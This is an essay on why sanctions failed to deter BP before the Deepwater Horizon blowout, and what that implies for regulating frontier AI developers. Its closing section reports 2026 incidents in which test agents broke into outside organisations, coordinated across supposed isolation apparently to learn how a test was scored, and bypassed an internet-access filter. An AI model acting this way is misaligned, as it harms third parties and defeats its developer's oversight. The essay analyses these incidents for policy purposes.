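The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the company responsible for an offshore well to pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, but capped its liability for other damage at $75 million. The cap covered harm to natural resources as well as losses to fishermen, hotels and other businesses. By March 2011 the government had not adjusted the cap for inflation, which would have raised it to about $125 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

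The $75 million liability cap could have weakened the company's incentive to prevent a spill. The company would not have had to pay for damage to the fishing and tourist industries above that amount, and the public would have borne the excess. A government trust fund could pay some of it, but only up to $1 billion per spill.

The cap did not protect BP. The company told a court in October 2010 that it had waived the cap, Claims Journal reported. Under pressure from the Obama administration, BP also set up a $20 billion compensation fund. Even without the waiver, BP would probably have lost the cap's protection, because the cap did not apply if the company caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule or if gross negligence caused it, and Judge Barbier found BP grossly negligent in 2014.

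Deterrence depends on what BP expected before the blowout, when it could not know that it would waive the liability cap. But the cap never covered penalties under the Clean Water Act, and BP's came to $5.5 billion in the 2015 settlement, according to Fortune (2015). Even if BP had expected to pay only that, a $1 million precaution would have been worth buying if it reduced the chance of such a spill by 1 in 5,500. The motives investigators described at Macondo were also more immediate, such as saving rig time and avoiding the cost of waste disposal.

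A company can also avoid the cost of a disaster if it is too poor to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this reduces the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000. An electric company with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

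In Shavell's model, care costs x, and more care reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm ℓ, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. But a company that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, worth less than ℓ, will minimize x + p(x)y instead. Suppose a $1 million precaution reduces the chance of a $2 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. It saves society an expected $2 million, but it saves a company with $100 million in assets only $100,000, so the company will not pay for it.

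The problem is smaller if the law holds a company liable only for negligence. A company can then escape liability by taking proper care, which may be worthwhile even if it could not afford to pay for an accident. But the Oil Pollution Act imposed strict liability, so a company had to pay even if it had been careful.

BP as a group could afford the cost of the blowout. It had net assets of $102 billion at the end of 2009, more than twice its $40.9 billion charge for the blowout. By July 2015, Fortune reported, the expected cost had risen to $53.8 billion, about half of those assets.

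Barbier held BP subsidiaries responsible, not the parent company. A parent can sometimes protect its own assets by letting a subsidiary fail, but BP did not do this. Although BP Exploration and Production signed the 2015 settlement, the group had recorded the cost of the spill in its own accounts since 2010.

The law required smaller offshore companies to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil their wells could spill. This was a tiny fraction of what Macondo cost. A company with little more than the required amount would have had much less to lose from a blowout than BP did.

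### Did BP misjudge the risk?

If BP expected to pay tens of billions of dollars for a blowout, its conduct at Macondo makes little financial sense unless its staff thought a blowout was extremely unlikely. The best evidence that they did is that Don Vidrine, who accepted the failed pressure test, was on the rig when the well blew out. If he had believed the well was about to explode, his own safety would have given him a strong reason to stop work, whatever he thought about BP's money.

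BP's executives also received reassuring figures. In BP's report for 2007, Hayward called safe and reliable operations "our greatest responsibility" and told shareholders that every part of the group was working to carry out the relevant recommendations of the Baker panel. The report's progress summary measured process safety by the number of oil spills of a barrel or more. These fell from 541 in 2005 to 340 in 2007 and 234 in 2009. BP's rate of recorded injuries fell by 29% between 2007 and 2009.

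A count of small spills is a poor guide to the chance of a blowout. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, and BP noted that the count fell in 2006 mostly because it had sold businesses and changed what it counted. Companies write annual reports to reassure investors, so the reports are weak evidence of what executives privately believed. But the figures fit the finding that BP watched the wrong measures.

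Even so, Judge Barbier found that BP's staff had been reckless and that the company made several decisions for the sake of profit. Both explanations can be true, because people under pressure to save time may find it easier to believe that a risk is small.

The deterrence model also treats a company as a single person, but the people who decide how to run a well do not bear most of the harm from a disaster. A manager such as John Guide, who complained about the time that additional centralizers would take, would be held responsible for a delay immediately, while the harm from a blowout would fall mainly on BP's shareholders and on people around the Gulf. Fines on the company affect such a manager only if the company turns them into instructions, budgets or consequences for individual employees.

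If a company underestimates the risk of an accident, a larger penalty does little to make it take precautions. Suppose BP thought a $1 million precaution would reduce the chance of a blowout by only one in a million. With $41 billion at stake, it would expect to save $41,000, so it would not buy the precaution. If the government threatened to fine it another $41 billion after a blowout, the expected saving would rise to $82,000, still far less than the precaution would cost.

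A fine for skipping the precaution is more useful because it can work even if the company's managers think a blowout is impossible. If inspectors caught half of all omissions, a fine of more than $2 million would be enough to make BP pay for the precaution. But the regulator has to know which precaution to require. MMS had no rules for the negative-pressure test, so it could not have fined BP for misreading the test.

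Penalties can also correct a mistaken belief by forcing managers to look at a hazard. BP's 2005 settlement with OSHA did this at Texas City by requiring outside experts to check equipment that BP had neglected. A similar order for the Gulf might have required BP to study how its crews tested cement and responded to kicks (unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well).

### How long the penalties took

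Several authorities penalized BP years after the event, including through two settlements in the table. Texas obtained $50 million in November 2011 over air pollution at Texas City, including emissions from the 2005 explosion, Insurance Journal reported. A federal judge approved BP's $20.8 billion settlement over Macondo in April 2016, according to The Texas Tribune (2016).

| Event | Sanction | Time between them | Before the blowout? |
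|---|---|---|---|
| Endicott waste dumping, ended 1995 | Sentence, Feb 2000 | More than 4 years | Yes |
| *Ocean King* fire, Aug 2002 | Offshore fine paid, July 2004 | 1 year 11 months | Yes |
| Second loss of control on the *Ocean King*, Nov 2002 | Offshore fine paid, Oct 2007 | 4 years 11 months | Yes |
| Texas City fire, March 2004 | Civil settlement, Sept 2010 | 6 years 6 months | No |
| Texas City explosion, March 2005 | OSHA settlement, Sept 2005 | 6 months | Yes |
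| Texas City explosion, March 2005 | Guilty plea accepted, March 2009 | 4 years | Yes |
| Texas City air pollution, from March 2005 | Settlement with Texas, Nov 2011 | 6 years 7 months | No |
| Prudhoe Bay leak, March 2006 | Criminal sentence, Nov 2007 | 1 year 9 months | Yes |
| Prudhoe Bay leak, March 2006 | Civil settlement, May 2011 | 5 years 2 months | No |
| Missed repair deadline at Texas City, Sept 2009 | OSHA settlement, Aug 2010 | 11 months | No |
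| Macondo blowout, April 2010 | Civil settlement approved, April 2016 | 6 years | Not applicable |

Of the ten sanctions for earlier events, four came after the blowout and could not have helped prevent it. Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $15 million penalty that arrives six and a half years late costs it about as much as an $8 million penalty imposed on time.

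The people in charge may also have left by the time a company is penalized. John Browne, who ran BP during the Texas City explosion and the Alaska leaks, stepped down on 1 May 2007. The Justice Department announced the plea deals that October, when his successor, Hayward, was running the company.

Delay also made it harder to increase the pressure on BP. In early 2010, BP was still contesting OSHA's largest allegation, that it had not kept the promises it made in the 2005 settlement after the Texas City refinery explosion. Other authorities therefore had no final ruling that BP had broken the settlement.

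Penalizing BP quickly was not enough, though. OSHA reached its first Texas City settlement within six months of the explosion, but BP still had not finished important work four years later. The *Ocean King* fines were also final well before the Macondo blowout, and faster payment would not have made them larger or required BP to retrain other crews.

### Which companies and faults the penalties covered

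Most of the sanctions applied to a single site or subsidiary. For example, OSHA's *Invoice/Debt Collection Notice* (2009) for the unfinished repairs was addressed to BP Products and covered only the Texas City refinery.

BP p.l.c. owned BP Products, so a $50 million fine on the subsidiary reduced the group's profits by about as much as the same fine on the parent would have. But orders to repair equipment or accept an auditor do not extend to the rest of a corporate group in the same way.

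The divisions between companies also made it harder for authorities to treat BP as a repeat offender. The EPA was weighing the group's wider record in its talks over federal contracts but had not reached a decision when the well blew out. No authority had increased BP's punishment based on its combined record at Texas City, in Alaska and in the Gulf.

The narrow scope of the penalties explains their failure better than the size of the fines does, although broader penalties would not necessarily have prevented the blowout. The Endicott sentence of 2000 covered BP's drilling in the Gulf, but it dealt with environmental management. A useful order would have had to cover the drilling business and require it to control the risk of a blowout.

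The way regulators calculated fines was another weakness. An inspector at a refinery may find anything from a faulty light fitting to a relief valve that could fail in an emergency. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when one inspection can uncover many kinds of violation, the fine for each should rise with the harm it could cause. Otherwise a company has no more reason to avoid a very dangerous violation than a minor one.

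OSHA charged the same amount for each willful violation at Texas City, whether or not the fault could have caused an explosion. A company trying to cut its fines as cheaply as possible would therefore fix the easiest faults first. After 2005, BP moved the trailers quickly but left the work on relief valves and automatic controls unfinished, which is consistent with this incentive.

That does not prove the fines caused BP to choose the easy work. Moving the trailers was also one of the best ways to save lives, and the engineering work would have taken longer under any system. But BP could learn little from the size of the fine about which job was more urgent. OSHA's 2010 agreement was better in this respect, because it set the shortest deadlines for the hazards missing the most protection.

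### Do inspections and penalties work elsewhere?

There is good evidence that inspections prevent ordinary injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go to the more dangerous workplaces, which would make inspections look less effective than they are.

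Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, wages or business survival. The reductions in injuries and costs are substantial for a visit by an inspector, but the comparison measured the effect of the whole inspection, including any advice, fines and orders to fix hazards, so it cannot show how much the fines contributed.

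It also provides very little evidence about disasters. Suppose a plant has a catastrophic accident once in every 1,000 years of operation, and researchers follow two groups of 409 plants for five years. They would expect about two catastrophes in the uninspected group. Even if inspections halved the risk, researchers would expect about one in the inspected group, and a difference of one accident could easily be due to chance.

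Researchers also cannot assume that measures that reduce injuries reduce the risk of an explosion. Between 2007 and 2009, BP's injury rate fell about three times as much as the rate in the California study, but the Macondo well blew out in April 2010.

Research on punishment, reviewed by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in 2013, suggests that the chance of being caught deters violations more than the severity of the penalty does. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) draws on Nagin's review and warns that companies may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, but that a large fine deters only if regulators have a realistic chance of detecting the violation.

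Nagin's evidence suggests that a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would deter a company more than a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. This conflicts with a simple version of the economic theory, in which people respond only to the expected penalty. If that were true, the two fines would deter equally, and a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more.

BP's record fits Nagin's view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. The cost of a blowout acted as an enormous but very unlikely penalty, and BP's staff did not give it enough weight. But most of the research on certainty and severity concerns crimes by individuals, and a company with lawyers and risk managers may respond differently. BP's case cannot settle whether companies do, because BP faced neither frequent nor large penalties for its conduct offshore.

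### How much one case can show

Nobody knows what BP would have done without the sanctions. They may have prevented a second explosion at Texas City, but the record would not show it. It is also unclear whether heavier penalties would have prevented the blowout, because a crew at a much better-managed company might still have misread the pressure test.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators searched BP's past for failures like Macondo because they knew the well had blown out. If BP's next disaster had been an explosion at its Ohio refinery, OSHA's 2006 fine there would now look like the obvious warning, and few people would have heard of the *Ocean King*.

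Many companies with poor records never have a catastrophe. Chevron and Dominion each paid MMS more in a single penalty than BP paid in the whole decade, and neither had a spill like Macondo in the Gulf. Companies other than BP had nearly all of the losses of well control reported in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and none of those led to a disaster on that scale. A regulator who predicted a catastrophe at every company with repeated violations would almost always have been wrong. Inspecting those companies more closely could still have been sensible, because an extra inspection costs very little compared with a $41 billion blowout.

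## Did the far larger penalties after 2010 change BP's conduct?

BP tightened its control of deepwater drilling after the Macondo blowout and has not had another like it. It is hard to say how much the penalties contributed, because BP began many of the changes before it pleaded guilty, and it was also paying for the spill, selling assets and adapting to stricter rules. Its record outside drilling is worse. In 2022 two workers died at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after an overflow much like the one at Texas City.

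### The guilty plea

In November 2012 BP Exploration and Production agreed to plead guilty to 14 crimes. Eleven were felony manslaughter, one for each man who died. Two were misdemeanors, for the spill and for the deaths of migratory birds. The last was felony obstruction of Congress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that a senior executive had manipulated estimates of the leak to support BP's public figure of 5,000 barrels a day. Government and independent scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000.

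Judge Sarah Vance accepted the plea in January 2013 and sentenced the company to pay $4 billion, more than three times the previous record for a US criminal case. The total consisted of $1.256 billion in fines, $2.394 billion for restoring the Gulf coast, and $350 million for research and training on oil spills.

The U.S. Department of Justice and BP defended these terms in separate parts of their *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013). Prosecutors listed the Endicott, Texas City, Prudhoe Bay and propane cases and argued that the punishment reflected the companies' "collective criminal history". BP replied that the company pleading guilty had no criminal record. A similar argument had helped BP Products in 2009, but in 2013 prosecutors used the group's record to justify a heavier sentence.

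BP's criminal fine for Deepwater Horizon could be so large only because BP agreed to the amount. The law capped the fine at $500,000 per death, so the 11 manslaughter counts produced just $5.5 million. Nearly all the rest came from the two environmental misdemeanors and depended on the provision prosecutors had used for Texas City, which allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime. BP could have argued that the losses were too complicated to calculate. It could also have cited a 2012 Supreme Court decision, *Southern Union*, to argue that a jury had to find the amount beyond a reasonable doubt. If BP had won on these points, its maximum fine would have been about $8.2 million.

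BP therefore accepted a fine 153 times larger than the one it might have faced after a trial. But a trial was also risky for BP, because the losses ran to many billions of dollars and a court that applied the provision could have fined it twice that amount.

### A probation written for drilling

The sentence included five years' probation, the longest the law allowed. The court that put BP Products on probation in 2009 had mostly ordered it to keep agreements it had already signed, but many of the new conditions addressed specific failures at Macondo.

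| What went wrong at Macondo | What BP had to do under the 2013 sentence |
|---|---|
| Well site leaders misread the negative-pressure test | Assess the competence of staff who oversee deepwater drilling |
| The cement at the bottom of the well failed | Have specialists review and approve important cement designs |
| An engineer in Houston did not look at the well's data | Run a center that monitors drilling in real time, and give the regulator access |
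| The blowout preventer did not seal the well | Use a minimum number of pipe-cutting blades, and have outsiders verify testing and maintenance |
| Work continued after a failed test | Maintain a safety organization that can stop any operation it considers unsafe |

BP also had to pay for three outside overseers. A process-safety monitor would review how BP managed the risk of major accidents, an ethics monitor would review its code of conduct and its dealings with regulators, and an auditor would check that BP met the conditions. BP's safety audits had to cover rigs it hired as well as any it owned, which mattered because BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon from Transocean.

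Detailed conditions made BP's 2013 probation easier to enforce. After the Lisburne spill in Alaska, prosecutors failed to enforce an earlier probation because they had to prove that BP had committed a new crime. Under the 2013 sentence, a missed equipment check could itself be a violation, even if nothing leaked.

The process-safety conditions still covered only deepwater drilling in the Gulf. BP's refineries were outside them.

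### How much of the cost was punishment?

BP also agreed to pay $525 million to settle a case brought by US securities regulators. The $20.8 billion civil settlement approved in 2016 included $5.5 billion in Clean Water Act penalties. The securities settlement, the Clean Water Act penalties and the criminal payments total about $10 billion, almost 90 times what BP had paid in safety and environmental penalties in the decade before the blowout.

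The disaster cost BP far more than the penalties alone. BP estimated the total at $42 billion in January 2013 and at $61.6 billion before tax in July 2016. Penalties were about a sixth of the later figure, even counting the $2.7 billion for restoration and research as a penalty. Most of the rest paid for cleanup, compensation and environmental damage, which BP would have owed even without a prosecution. BP's stock market value also fell, from $178.7 billion shortly before the blowout to $132.6 billion at the end of 2012.

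The offshore regulator, BSEE, could add very little to BP's penalties. In October 2011 it issued 15 violations to BP, Transocean and Halliburton, seven of them to BP, and the law allowed fines of up to $35,000 a day for each, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. If BSEE had charged the maximum for all 15 on each of the 87 days that oil flowed, the three companies would have owed $45.7 million, about 1% of what BP alone paid in the criminal case. BP's share would have been about $21.3 million. BSEE later issued BP five more violations, which these totals exclude.

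Prosecutors had less success with individuals. They charged both well site leaders, Don Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, with manslaughter, and a former executive, David Rainey, with obstruction of Congress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in 2015, although BP had admitted in its own plea that Vidrine and Kaluza negligently caused the 11 deaths. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanor and received probation, a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offense, and Rainey was acquitted in a separate trial.

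### New rules for the whole industry

The government broke up MMS in stages. It first moved revenue collection to a separate office, and in October 2011 it gave safety enforcement to BSEE and leasing to another bureau. After that, inspectors no longer worked for the agency that collected the royalties.

Offshore companies also had to adopt safety and environmental management systems, which cover hazard analysis, changes in procedure, training and emergency response. This requirement was broader than the version BP had opposed in 2009. New drilling rules in October 2010 required negative-pressure tests, so regulators could now cite a company for skipping one.

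The maximum fine changed much less. Congress set it at $20,000 a day in 1990, and by 2025 the government had raised it only for inflation, to about $56,000. The regulator would still need almost 300 days of violations to charge the $16.4 million that the violation in the earlier example merited.

BSEE has at least sometimes used more of its power than MMS did. BSEE's *Civil Penalties Program* (2025) lists $883,568 paid by Byron Energy, a small producer, for failing to maintain a brake on a rig's hoist over 28 days in 2019. That penalty, about $31,600 a day, was larger than all 12 that BP paid MMS in the decade before Macondo. But Byron paid in October 2023, four years after the violation, so long delays still occurred.

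### What BP changed, and when

BP issued interim guidance on negative-pressure tests in December 2010. Early in 2011 it set up a safety organization independent of the business units, with specialists posted to local operations. Bob Dudley, the new chief executive, said that if they believed an operation needed to stop, "then it stops." In July 2011 BP adopted voluntary drilling standards for the Gulf that were stricter than the law required. It also ended or declined to renew contracts with 28 contractors in 2010 and 2011.

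All of this happened before prosecutors filed charges in November 2012, so the sentence cannot have started these reforms. The threat of prosecution may have encouraged them, since the criminal investigation began before BP had sealed the well. The court made some of the changes compulsory and brought in outsiders to check them.

Those outside checks were valuable because the reforms BP had announced earlier did not prevent the Macondo blowout. After Texas City, BP created a central safety department, and from 2008 it introduced a company-wide system for managing operating risk. In 2013 it described both to the court as evidence that it learned from accidents.

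BP did not publicly report any serious breach found by the monitors. BP (2016) told the EPA that neither monitor had identified a violation of probation during 2015 and that the auditor had found no failure to carry out the court's plan. BP had reason to give a favorable account, but a false one would have been risky because the monitors also reported directly to the Justice Department.

The monitors asked for improvements. The ethics monitor made recommendations on the role of senior managers and the board, on how BP recorded internal investigations, and on making ethics part of everyday work in the Gulf. A second report extended some of these recommendations to BP's other US businesses. BP did not receive the ethics monitor's first report until March 2015, more than two years into the probation, and the process-safety monitor's report came that July.

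BP's agreement with the EPA over federal contracts ran until March 2019. An internal BP note recorded that the company had completed all of the agreement's milestones, of which there were more than 3,250. In a list of business risks from about the same time, BP staff included a failure to sustain the ethics improvements "beyond the term of the Monitor". They evidently thought some of the progress might depend on outside supervision.

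### Fewer accidents, or fewer plants?

After Macondo, BP began to publish its number of tier 1 events, a better measure of process safety than the small spills it had counted before. A tier 1 event is a leak or other release in the most serious category, such as one that injures a worker, causes a costly fire or exceeds a set quantity. BP reported 74 in 2011 and 20 in 2013. The number then leveled off, at 16 in 2016 and 18 in 2017 (BP, 2018) and 16 in 2018 (BP, 2019).

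The early drop is large, but BP was also getting smaller. It planned to sell about $38 billion of assets between 2010 and 2013, including the Texas City refinery, partly to pay for the spill. A company with fewer refineries and pipelines will have fewer leaks even if it runs the remaining ones no better. The published totals do not adjust for this. They also cannot be compared with totals from before the blowout, because the industry adopted the tier 1 definition only in 2010.

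The absence of another disaster on the scale of Macondo is also weak evidence. BP had drilled in the Gulf for decades before 2010 without one, so another 16 years without one would have been likely even if nothing had changed. Comparing BP with companies that faced the new rules but not the penalties would have the same problem.

Still, the sentence imposed new requirements that specialists approve cement designs and that BP assess the people who interpreted the tests. Both requirements reduce the chance of repeating specific errors from 20 April 2010, even if the effect doesn't show up in accident figures.

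### The Toledo fire

Events at the refinery in Oregon, Ohio, which BP ran for a joint venture with Husky, give some evidence of whether the company had learned anything outside drilling. On 20 September 2022 a leak shut down one of the refinery's units, which left fewer places to send naphtha, a flammable liquid used to make gasoline. That evening an operator opened a valve to a tower in another part of the refinery to lower the level in a drum that was too full. The tower overflowed through an open bypass line into a second drum, which normally held only gas.

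Control-room operators had received 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours, far more than they could handle. One operator told workers outside to drain the second drum "as fast as you guys can". The drum's drain pipes were too small, and two of the workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened valves and a flange, releasing the liquid onto the ground. They may have thought it was mostly water. Vapor from the liquid ignited at 6:46 p.m., and both men died.

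The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a clear precursor in 2019, when naphtha reached the same drum through the same bypass line and workers drained it without a fire. BP investigated but recommended only ways to stop a different piece of equipment from clogging. BP had also identified, but not installed, an automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower got too full.

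The board compared the fire with the 2005 Texas City explosion and found that in both accidents a tower overflowed into a vessel that could not handle the liquid, operators had no display comparing the liquid entering the tower with the liquid leaving it, and no automatic system stopped the flow. After the explosion, the board had recommended such displays and controls only for the Texas City refinery. BP had closed out every recommendation from that investigation, but the Toledo refinery still had neither safeguard.

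Industry guidance on overfilled vessels was poor, as BP could point out and the board agreed, but ExxonMobil did not wait for it to improve. After Texas City, the company assessed about 500 of its vessels for the risk of overfilling and found that 30% needed extra protection.

In 2007, the Baker panel warned BP that its Toledo refinery had a weak safety culture and recommended regular surveys of process-safety culture at BP's US refineries. BP told the board that it knew of no such assessment at Toledo since then. The 2013 probation did not require one, since its process-safety monitor dealt with drilling.

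OSHA proposed a penalty of $156,250 for ten serious violations and one minor one. BP earned that amount about every three minutes that year, when it made a record profit of $28 billion (Insurance Journal, 2023). The proposed penalty was also tiny compared with the cost of the fire, which the board put at $597 million in damage and lost use of the refinery.

OSHA's penalties at Toledo did not rise over time either. In 2010 it proposed $3.04 million for violations that included inadequate pressure relief, according to ISHN's *OSHA hammers BP again* (2010). A judge later struck out most of that penalty. After the fire, OSHA again cited BP for failing to evaluate pressure relief properly. Although two people had died, OSHA classed the violations as serious instead of willful and proposed a fine about a twentieth of what it had proposed in 2010.

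BP had agreed to sell its half of the refinery six weeks before the fire, and the sale closed in February 2023. When the board published its findings in 2024, it sent its recommendations for the plant to the new owner and made none to BP, which still operated two other US refineries.

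## What does the BP record imply for overseeing AI developers?

BP's record gives regulators of frontier AI developers good reason to judge the whole company, act on near misses and check that repairs happen, but less reason to rely on fines. US state laws on frontier AI set small penalties and give regulators almost no power to stop dangerous work. Yet in 2026, AI agents at two leading developers broke into outside computer systems during tests.

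The lessons of BP's history for AI developers are mostly inferred from what the oil and AI industries have in common. *The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026) applies the disaster's lessons to advanced nuclear energy. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating AI developers as companies, but it takes its precedents from financial services and insurance. The two industries also differ in ways that weaken several of the lessons from BP.

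### What the law can do to an AI developer

California enacted the first state law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

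The heaviest duties in all three fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading its developer's control.

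The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act. Its sources are AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Higher for repeat violations? | Who enforces it | Can an authority stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | Attorney general, in court | The act gives no such power |
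| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, up to $3 million each | Attorney general, in court | Only a ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, up to $3 million each | Attorney general, in court | Only a ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same maximum | European Commission | The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

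New York and Illinois allow larger penalties for repeat violations, even when the violations are severe. OSHA could not fine BP more per violation for repeating willful violations at Texas City, because willful violations already carried the maximum fine. But the state penalties are low, and lawmakers had considered much larger ones. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed a $10 million penalty, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

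An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those caps also come to $10 million and $30 million, but they would have risen as training became more expensive.

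OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $3 million, the New York and Illinois maximum for a repeat violation, in about 79 minutes. The EU maximum for a company with that turnover would be $600 million.

The penalty can also be small compared with the gain from breaking a rule. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could release a model a week early by skipping a test its framework requires, and the model would add 5% to that revenue. The extra week would bring in about $19 million before costs. California's maximum penalty is about a twentieth of that, so it would not deter the company even if the attorney general were certain to win. The EU maximum would outweigh the gain if the company thought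 its chance of paying it was more than about 3%.

State officials might be able to raise the total penalty by counting more violations, as OSHA did at Texas City. Neither the California act nor the New York act defines how to count violations, so an attorney general could try to count each model, or each broken promise in a framework, as a separate violation. A developer would probably contest that, and BP's challenge to OSHA's notices took ten months to settle.

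The ban on operating without a disclosure statement is a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. A company can file the statement without showing that a model is safe.

The EU has a stronger power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a company withdraw a model, or that it take safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A company that does not comply can face a fine under Article 101, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But the power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to models on the market, and the incidents of 2026 happened during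 tests and training.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with computer tools, could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

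METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the attack's main purpose was apparently to work out how the test was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet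 curbs* (2026).

These incidents probably count as precursors, because they share causes with some of the catastrophes the state laws describe. In each case an agent went beyond the limits its developer had set, and the developer's barriers failed to stop it. The limited harm is weak evidence that the danger was small. MMS seems to have overlooked this when it fined BP less for the second loss of control on the *Ocean King* than for the first.

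The incidents may, however, be better evidence of poor test setups than of how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had set its agents hacking tasks and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. Setting up a dangerous test safely is still part of a developer's job, just as installing a diverter correctly was part of BP's.

The offshore industry had a record of how many losses of well control ended in disaster. Regulators have no comparable record for AI, so they cannot estimate how likely an escape from a test is to lead to catastrophe.

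California's law would not clearly have required a report on a break-in of this kind. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

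An agent that broke into a company's network would probably fall outside the first three unless it hurt someone or caused catastrophic damage. The fourth covers deception but excludes tests designed to provoke it, and an agent that found an open route to the internet might not have deceived anyone. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The gap is partly deliberate. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. By contrast, OSHA's 2005 settlement with BP required reports of process-safety near misses.

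### Investigations and voluntary pauses

The companies themselves imposed the most visible consequences of these incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September incident, it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

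On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an inquiry into the AI industry, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither inquiry by itself makes a developer pay a penalty or stop work.

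On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord, which has no legal force, as an agreement to "self-police".

Speed was one clear advantage the voluntary pauses had over the penalties against BP. OpenAI announced its first pause within a month of tracing the July attack to its agents. The fastest major penalty for a BP accident took six months, and some took more than five years.

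Their weakness is that the company decides how much to stop and when to start again. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest planned run. The agent may have been in a different run, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early. But no outside body had to agree that the July problems were fixed, and a developer that fears falling behind a competitor has a strong reason to decide that its problems are fixed.

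### Judge the whole company

Most of the sanctions against BP covered only a single site or subsidiary, and a court could treat BP Products as a first offender even though BP's Alaskan company had a conviction. The AI equivalent would be a sanction that covered only one of a developer's models.

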